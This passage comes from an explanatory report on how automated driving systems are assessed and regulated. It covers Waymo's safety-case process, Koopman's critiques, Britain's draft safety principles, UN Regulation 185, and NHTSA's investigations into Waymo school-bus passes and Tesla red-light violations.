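The driver behind will usually be at fault for such a crash, but the ADS can still affect how often it happens. Suppose the ADS and a car 15 m behind it are both travelling at 13.4 m/s. The driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the ADS brakes at 6 m/s², the other car hits it at about 7.8 m/s (17 mph). If the ADS brakes at 3 m/s², the other car stops about 10 m behind it. Braking more gently requires an extra 15 m of stopping distance, so the ADS has to decide earlier to stop.

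An assessor should ask why the ADS stopped each time, how hard it braked, and whether it could have started braking earlier. Someone should check the video to see whether there was anything to stop for. The developer should report collisions per stop as well as per mile, because a vehicle in city traffic stops more often than one on a quiet road.

The answers show which part of the case is wrong. If the ADS stopped for objects that weren't there, the perception sub-claim has failed. If it braked late for real pedestrians, the developer should change how it approaches crossings. If most of the hits came at red lights after gentle braking, the comparison with human drivers may be unfair, perhaps because the ADS stops on amber when many of them would drive on.

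The developer should delay release if the stops are unnecessary and happen on fast roads, where a hit from behind could be serious. If all 12 impacts were slow and the cause is known, a limited release may be reasonable while engineers correct it. Waymo's approval process allows for this by letting managers restrict the ODD, introduce software gradually, limit the fleet's mileage or divide the mileage between cities. For any limited release, the safety case should state what result would end it.

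These numbers are invented. The insurance institute's study found no sign that Waymos are hit from behind unusually often.

### Unpublished thresholds and in-house judges

Waymo's 2025 paper contains no numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell whether one failure to yield in 500 turns would pass. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first agree on what to measure. They refer readers to other Waymo papers on how the company sets some of its targets.

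The reply explains why Waymo has not proposed a universal standard, but not why it can't publish its own current targets with a warning that they may change. Outsiders can check Waymo's crash rates from public reports, but they have no similar way to check how often its vehicles fail to yield, which is more relevant to how the ADS chooses gaps.

Developers also judge their own safety cases. At Waymo, a committee of senior leaders receives reports from the specialists responsible for each method and makes a recommendation to a Safety Board. A separate team writes the safety case, the specialists check its accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This separation makes it harder for engineers to approve their own work, but everyone involved works for a company that benefits from the release.

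Philip Koopman, a principal contributor to UL 4600, explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* (2021) that the standard requires an independent assessor, who can work for the developer. The developer doesn't have to show the safety case to the public or to any third party. Companies have legitimate reasons for keeping some technical details private, and their employees understand the system best. A practical compromise would be to let an outside assessor see the whole case, choose which evidence to trace back to the original data, and publish the conclusions.

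Public documents cannot replace that access. According to Axios, the voluntary safety reports that American developers file with NHTSA vary in depth and rigour, and some resemble marketing brochures. Loba and colleagues find that such reports often only imply their argument, so an assessor cannot see which evidence supports which claim.

### When a good average is not enough

Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, uses a thought experiment to criticise reliance on averages. In it, automated vehicles replace every human driver in the United States, and annual road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But everyone killed is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding vehicle that has run a red light. Koopman argues that the public would not accept this.

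The example is deliberately extreme, but an average can also hide milder patterns. The insurance institute's study found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. This may only be because robotaxis do more of their driving at night, so an assessor would need the mileage by time of day before attributing the larger share to a perception problem.

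Koopman also argues that absence of unreasonable risk is too weak a standard. An ADS could drive like an average 18-year-old and crash more often than older drivers, yet have no single defect for a regulator to identify. This is a fair criticism of a system that relies on recalls. It is a weaker criticism of the UN and EU rules, under which risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a competent and careful driver.

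Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether the language of risk and safety needs to change. Their earlier work lists problems that an overall comparison with human drivers can miss, such as negligent driving and the transfer of risk between groups. Nolte and colleagues reply that existing definitions of risk already allow for more than physical harm, and could cover violations of values such as mobility and legality. Either approach could cover a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance, so the dispute is mostly about terminology. An assessor can avoid it by naming each kind of harm in the safety case.

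The more important disagreement is about how to decide whether an ADS is acceptable. Koopman wants a minimum standard for each aspect of safety, including crash rates, defensive driving, road rules and the risk to particular groups. An ADS that failed any one standard would be unacceptable, however well it did on the others. Waymo's criteria already include separate assessments of vulnerable road users and high-severity risk, but the company does not treat every failed target as a reason to block deployment. However, Favarò and colleagues say that a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past.

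Koopman's approach would stop a developer from offsetting failures to yield to motorcycles with good results elsewhere. Its weakness is that a safe release can fail a test by chance. If each of twelve independent tests wrongly failed 5% of safe releases, 46% of safe releases would fail at least one. A developer could respond by collecting more data after a narrow failure, under rules set before the first test. The developer would keep the minimum standard and delay the release until the new result was available.

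## Approving the vehicle and watching it in service

A developer that has finished its safety case may still need permission to put the vehicle on the road. Under the British and UN systems, an authority examines the evidence before release and monitors the vehicle afterwards. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal regulators act mainly when a defect appears.

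### Britain's test: "safely and legally"

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up three stages of control in Great Britain. Type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards, authorisation determines whether it may drive itself, and an in-use regulator monitors it afterwards. To be authorised, a vehicle must pass the self-driving test in section 1 of the Act. It must have a feature that is designed to let it travel autonomously and is capable of doing so "safely and legally".

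Under the Act, a vehicle travels "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. A vehicle must meet both standards, so it can fail for running red lights despite a good crash record, or for turning blind across a motorcycle's path despite following every traffic rule.

The Act also requires a statement of safety principles, and the Secretary of State for Transport must have "particular regard" to it when applying the test. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), published in June, proposes ten principles. The table applies each one to a right turn across oncoming traffic, using illustrative questions that are not part of the draft.

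| Draft principle | A question about the turn |
|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Does the ADS yield to oncoming traffic and to people waiting to cross the exit? |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle | Does it complete the turn smoothly if it has to brake halfway? |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Does it allow for a motorcycle hidden behind a van? |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather conditions | Does it wait for a longer gap in the rain? |
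| 5. Behave predictably | Can an oncoming driver tell that it is waiting? |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | Does it yield to motorcycles as reliably as to cars? |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users | Does it leave enough room for a slow pedestrian? |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Does it respond correctly to an approaching ambulance? |
| 9. Operate only within its design limits | Does it avoid the turn in fog if its ODD excludes fog? |
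| 10. Take account of the territory | Do its test data come from comparable junctions and drivers? |

Rule compliance is therefore one of ten considerations, but the first principle is broader than the "legally" half of the test because it covers the whole Highway Code, including rules that use "should". Failing to give way to someone waiting at the kerb may not be an offence in itself, but it would still count against the vehicle.

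The draft does not rank the principles. If an ambulance comes up behind an ADS at a red light, the ADS should stay behind the line under principle 1, but under principle 8 it might be better to cross it. The developer has to resolve such conflicts itself and persuade the Secretary of State that it chose well.

The safety principles are still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports that the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027.

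### Careful and competent, but how careful?

The Act requires the principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. Ministers could have set a higher standard than careful and competent driving, but the draft does not.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered three safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When an earlier government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

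The Department for Transport argues that a careful and competent driver is already better than an average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or careless. The draft also matches the standard in the new UN regulation, which makes it easier for companies to sell the same vehicle in several countries. Nobody has defined a higher standard. When the department asked what better driving would look like, many answers described the behaviour people expected of a careful and competent driver. The department expects extra British requirements to delay the vehicles and any reduction in deaths they bring.

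Critics consider the standard too low for machines that don't get tired and can look in every direction at once. Research by DG Cities, which the department cites, found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. But one respondent warned that a higher standard might make automated vehicles so cautious that human drivers around them become more aggressive.

A more practical objection is that the phrase is vague. People in six public workshops moderately supported it but often found it ambiguous. They described careful driving in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, rather than crash rates. The department takes the same approach, and Britain's driving test agency has adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, has a more concrete definition for automated lane keeping: a driver good enough to enter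 the training programme for driving examiners.

Testing behaviour suits an unprotected turn, because an examiner can see whether the vehicle creeps forward for a better view. The department also reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be that safe and the roads will improve. Neither conclusion is certain. Thousands of vehicles share the same software, so they can share a fault that no test drive revealed. Roads could also get worse if cheap robotaxis add traffic. If a fleet had 20% fewer crashes per mile than the drivers it replaced but people travelled 30% more miles, crashes would rise by 4%.

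### The case against a numerical target

Some respondents wanted a number, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department gives several reasons for refusing:

- British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term.
- Crash risk varies between types of road, and local police data are not always reliable enough for a fair benchmark.
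- Crash statistics arrive too late to help with the decision to authorise a vehicle.

There are good reasons not to require a crash rate before release. A fleet must drive hundreds of millions of miles before regulators can draw firm conclusions about deaths at junctions, and no new entrant will have driven that far.

The case for having no numerical limits at all is weaker. Developers can measure failures to yield per turn on a track, in simulation and in supervised trials, long before crash rates are meaningful. EU law already sets numerical thresholds for turning across traffic. Anyone who judges the risk of an infraction "acceptably low" must have some idea of how low, even if it is unwritten. Publishing limits for a few important behaviours would give developers a target and let outsiders check whether the government treats companies alike.

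Principle 10 restricts which comparisons a developer can use. Data about human drivers should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules. Waymo's American crash benchmark, which includes drunk drivers, would not meet this description. A model of an attentive driver comes closer, provided it is fitted to British roads.

After release, the Secretary of State must assess the fleet's performance every year, including how well it matches the principles, and publish the conclusions. The in-use regulator will have powers to demand data and impose sanctions, and a separate body will investigate incidents. The department says it will develop the monitoring measures later. The choice of measures matters for junctions because an annual report that counted only collisions would miss cases where an oncoming driver braked in time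 to avoid one.

### The UN regulation

Vehicle makers in many countries work to regulations that governments negotiate at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Its vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two texts that share a technical foundation but differ in legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that the United States, China and others can choose to follow.

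The binding text, draft Regulation 185, is not yet law, despite headlines announcing its adoption. In a legal notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. Even then, as electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) points out, it will not automatically allow driverless vehicles onto public roads; each country will still decide that for itself.

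Manufacturers will have four main duties. They must run a safety management system (an organised process for finding and controlling risks), submit a safety case, show that their simulations and other tests are credible, and monitor vehicles in service, reporting significant events. An authority audits this material and can run its own confirmatory tests. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant events.

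The regulation contains few fixed tests with a pass mark. Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the regulation relies more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on such tests, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This suits a technology that changes every few weeks, but it requires the authority's staff to find the weak point in an argument that the company's best engineers wrote.

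The draft global text, as quoted by the American trade body Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), has separate requirements for compliance and safety, as Britain does. One clause requires that the ADS "shall comply with traffic rules" under the law that applies where it operates, and another requires that its driving "shall not cause collisions". The general standard is that the ADS must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

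Read literally, both clauses are absolute. The alliance objects that no system can guarantee that it will never cause a collision, because sensors can be blocked and people are unpredictable. It would prefer American rules to replace both clauses with a test of unreasonable risk. A proposed guidance note from the engineering association SAE, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, deals with part of the objection. If the ADS helped to cause a collision during approval testing, the manufacturer would have to find the root cause and show that it had fixed the problem before approval, so a collision would not automatically mean rejection.

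Another guidance proposal, from Britain, concerns the clause against unreasonably disrupting traffic. It would make clear that waiting at an unprotected turn is normal interaction, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. This protects a developer whose vehicle waits for a proper gap, but leaves open when a wait becomes unreasonably long. The European Commission proposed judging test coverage by a combination of operating environment, driving competencies, scenario types and compliance with road rules, because none of these is enough alone.

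The third concerns the competent and careful driver. Under the proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a manufacturer may use a reference driver, a set of expected behaviours or a combination, with none treated as better than the others, and must explain its choice. A manufacturer could therefore use either Waymo's modelled driver or the British examiners' framework, but it could also pick whichever its vehicle passes more easily. An authority could guard against that by asking for results under both.

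In a September 2026 document listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them. An authority that follows only the assessment section could therefore approve a vehicle without checking everything the regulation requires.

### American regulators act on defects

The United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving systems in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the general federal standards, and NHTSA can investigate a suspected safety defect afterwards. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on obeying the laws of several jurisdictions. The comment period runs until July 2027.

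American groups disagree about how far the UN text should change this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the global regulation but says a federal standard can't simply require compliance with traffic rules, because states and cities write those rules and often leave room for judgement. It also says that keeping a software version for every jurisdiction is impracticable. The association of state motor vehicle administrators, AAMVA (2026), wants an explicit duty to obey local law, documents showing how the ADS handles differences between states, and a central record of violations.

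The alliance is right that federal law requires standards in objective terms. But a robotaxi company that operates in Georgia and Texas already has to follow both states' rules, so documenting how it does so adds paperwork without adding an engineering problem.

Because NHTSA has no approval stage, it usually learns of rule violations through complaints, crash reports and videos. It has treated some violations, such as Tesla's rolling stops, as potential defects.

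**Waymo and school buses.** American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped while children cross. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front while children were getting off. Waymo said that the bus was partly blocking the driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop arm weren't visible from there. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

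The problem extended beyond one driveway. In November the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cameras on its buses had recorded Waymo vehicles passing them illegally 19 times since the start of the school year. It said several of these violations had happened after Waymo updated its software, and asked the company to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses. Waymo declined. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, but the remedy was a software update already in place. The district reported further violations after that update, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, began its own inquiry.

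Waymo said nobody had been hurt and pointed to its low rate of crashes with pedestrians. The law exists because drivers can't see a child who steps out from in front of a bus, and nineteen passes without an injury are very little evidence of how great that danger is.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, into about 2.9 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving", which requires a supervising driver. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, involving 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Some cars had run red lights, and others had entered oncoming lanes. By December, reported violations had risen to about 80.

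These reports can't give a violation rate, since nobody outside Tesla knows how many red lights the cars met, and many drivers never report mistakes they corrected. NHTSA can open an investigation without a rate, but it needs to know whether the supervising driver had enough warning to intervene, which it set out to examine. Several of the red-light reports came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA noted that Tesla had taken action. Investigators should check whether that action corrected how the software reads signals or only how it handles that junction.

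### Traffic violations without a driver in California

Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo in September 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They couldn't issue a ticket because the state's ticketing rules were written for cars with human drivers.

Since 1 July 2026, a California law, Assembly Bill 1777, has allowed an officer who sees a driverless vehicle break a traffic law to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must pass it to the California DMV within 72 hours. The notice doesn't bring an automatic fine, but the DMV issues the permits that driverless fleets need and can restrict or suspend them.

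Notices suit software better than fines do. A fine is meant to change one driver's habits, but if one robotaxi makes an illegal U-turn, every vehicle in the fleet might do the same in that place. A US$200 fine would have little effect on the company, but it could lose permission to make a manoeuvre that repeatedly draws notices.

Police will still issue notices only for violations they see. Few officers stand at junctions watching whether a turning robotaxi makes an oncoming driver brake, and a city that assigns more officers to traffic may issue more notices for the same driving. A low number of notices is therefore weak evidence of compliance. The company's own monitor, applied to every turn, should find far more violations than the police do, and if it finds fewer, something is wrong with the monitor.

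### From a violation back to the rules

A violation on the road is also evidence that something in the safety case was wrong. The school-bus recall shows how much has to change and why a software fix alone is not enough.

Engineers first need to know why the vehicle passed the bus. It may not have detected the lights, or it may have detected them and applied the wrong rule. It may have stopped correctly, but its software then wrongly allowed it to go. A remote worker, if one was helping, may have given it a wrong answer. Each cause needs a different fix, and 19 violations may have more than one cause.

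Next comes the rule set. Suppose the developer had written the duty like this:

```
always ((a school bus is stopped with its red lights flashing)
   implies eventually (ego stops))
```

The Atlanta vehicle would satisfy this formula, because it did stop before driving around the bus. A better version prohibits the dangerous act:

```
always ((a school bus is stopped with its red lights flashing
         and state law requires ego to stop for it)
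   implies ego does not pass the bus)
```

The second condition matters because states have different exceptions, for example for traffic on the other side of a divided road. The definition of "pass" must also cover a car leaving a driveway beside the bus. Once the formula is right, the developer should run it on old recordings. Any earlier passes it finds give a better idea of how long the fault existed and how many encounters the fleet handled correctly.

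Besides a replay of the Atlanta video, the new tests should include buses at different angles, a stop arm hidden by another vehicle, lights that start flashing as the ADS draws level with the bus, and a child who appears after the ADS has stopped. Some tests should also check whether the repair causes harm. For example, if the ADS now brakes hard for every parked yellow bus, other drivers may rear-end it.

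A clean period after the update proves less than it seems to. Suppose the old software illegally passed one in 200 stopped buses, and the updated fleet then meets 300 without a violation. If the update had changed nothing, the chance of such a clean run would still be:

```
(1 − 1/200)^300 ≈ 0.22
```

Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 600 clean encounters, and showing that the remaining rate is acceptable takes more. A developer can stage many of these encounters on a track before the school day starts. Until it has enough of them, the developer could keep its vehicles away from school-bus routes at the relevant times, much as the Austin district asked.

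The violation contradicts the safety case's sub-claim that the ADS follows traffic rules, so besides recording that the fault is closed, the developer should explain why its earlier evidence supported that sub-claim. Perhaps the test scenarios contained too few school buses, or the monitor used the faulty formula. The same gap could affect other temporary signals, such as a crossing guard's sign, so the developer should check those too. The developer should also add a new claim that the update works, with its own evidence, and state in advance what would disprove it. One more illegal pass under the conditions the update was meant to fix would be a sensible choice.

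Regulators can support this process by collecting data on more than injuries and towed vehicles. A reporting threshold based only on those outcomes would have missed all 19 passes in Austin. AAMVA proposes tracking violations and near misses, and periodically updating safety cases with operating data, which would also help with unprotected turns.

GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of possible warning signs of a crash, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. But distance to the vehicle ahead is almost no help in judging the risk from a car approaching from the opposite direction. For the turn, a regulator would do better to collect the time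 between the ADS clearing the oncoming lane and the next vehicle arriving, and how hard that vehicle braked.

Japan told the UN drafting group that end-to-end systems make it difficult to reproduce a failure or find its root cause. Engineers may be able to retrain the model on school-bus scenes without learning why the vehicle drove off. They can still correct the formula, add the tests and count the encounters, but without a confirmed cause they need to test more widely before they can argue that the fault is gone.
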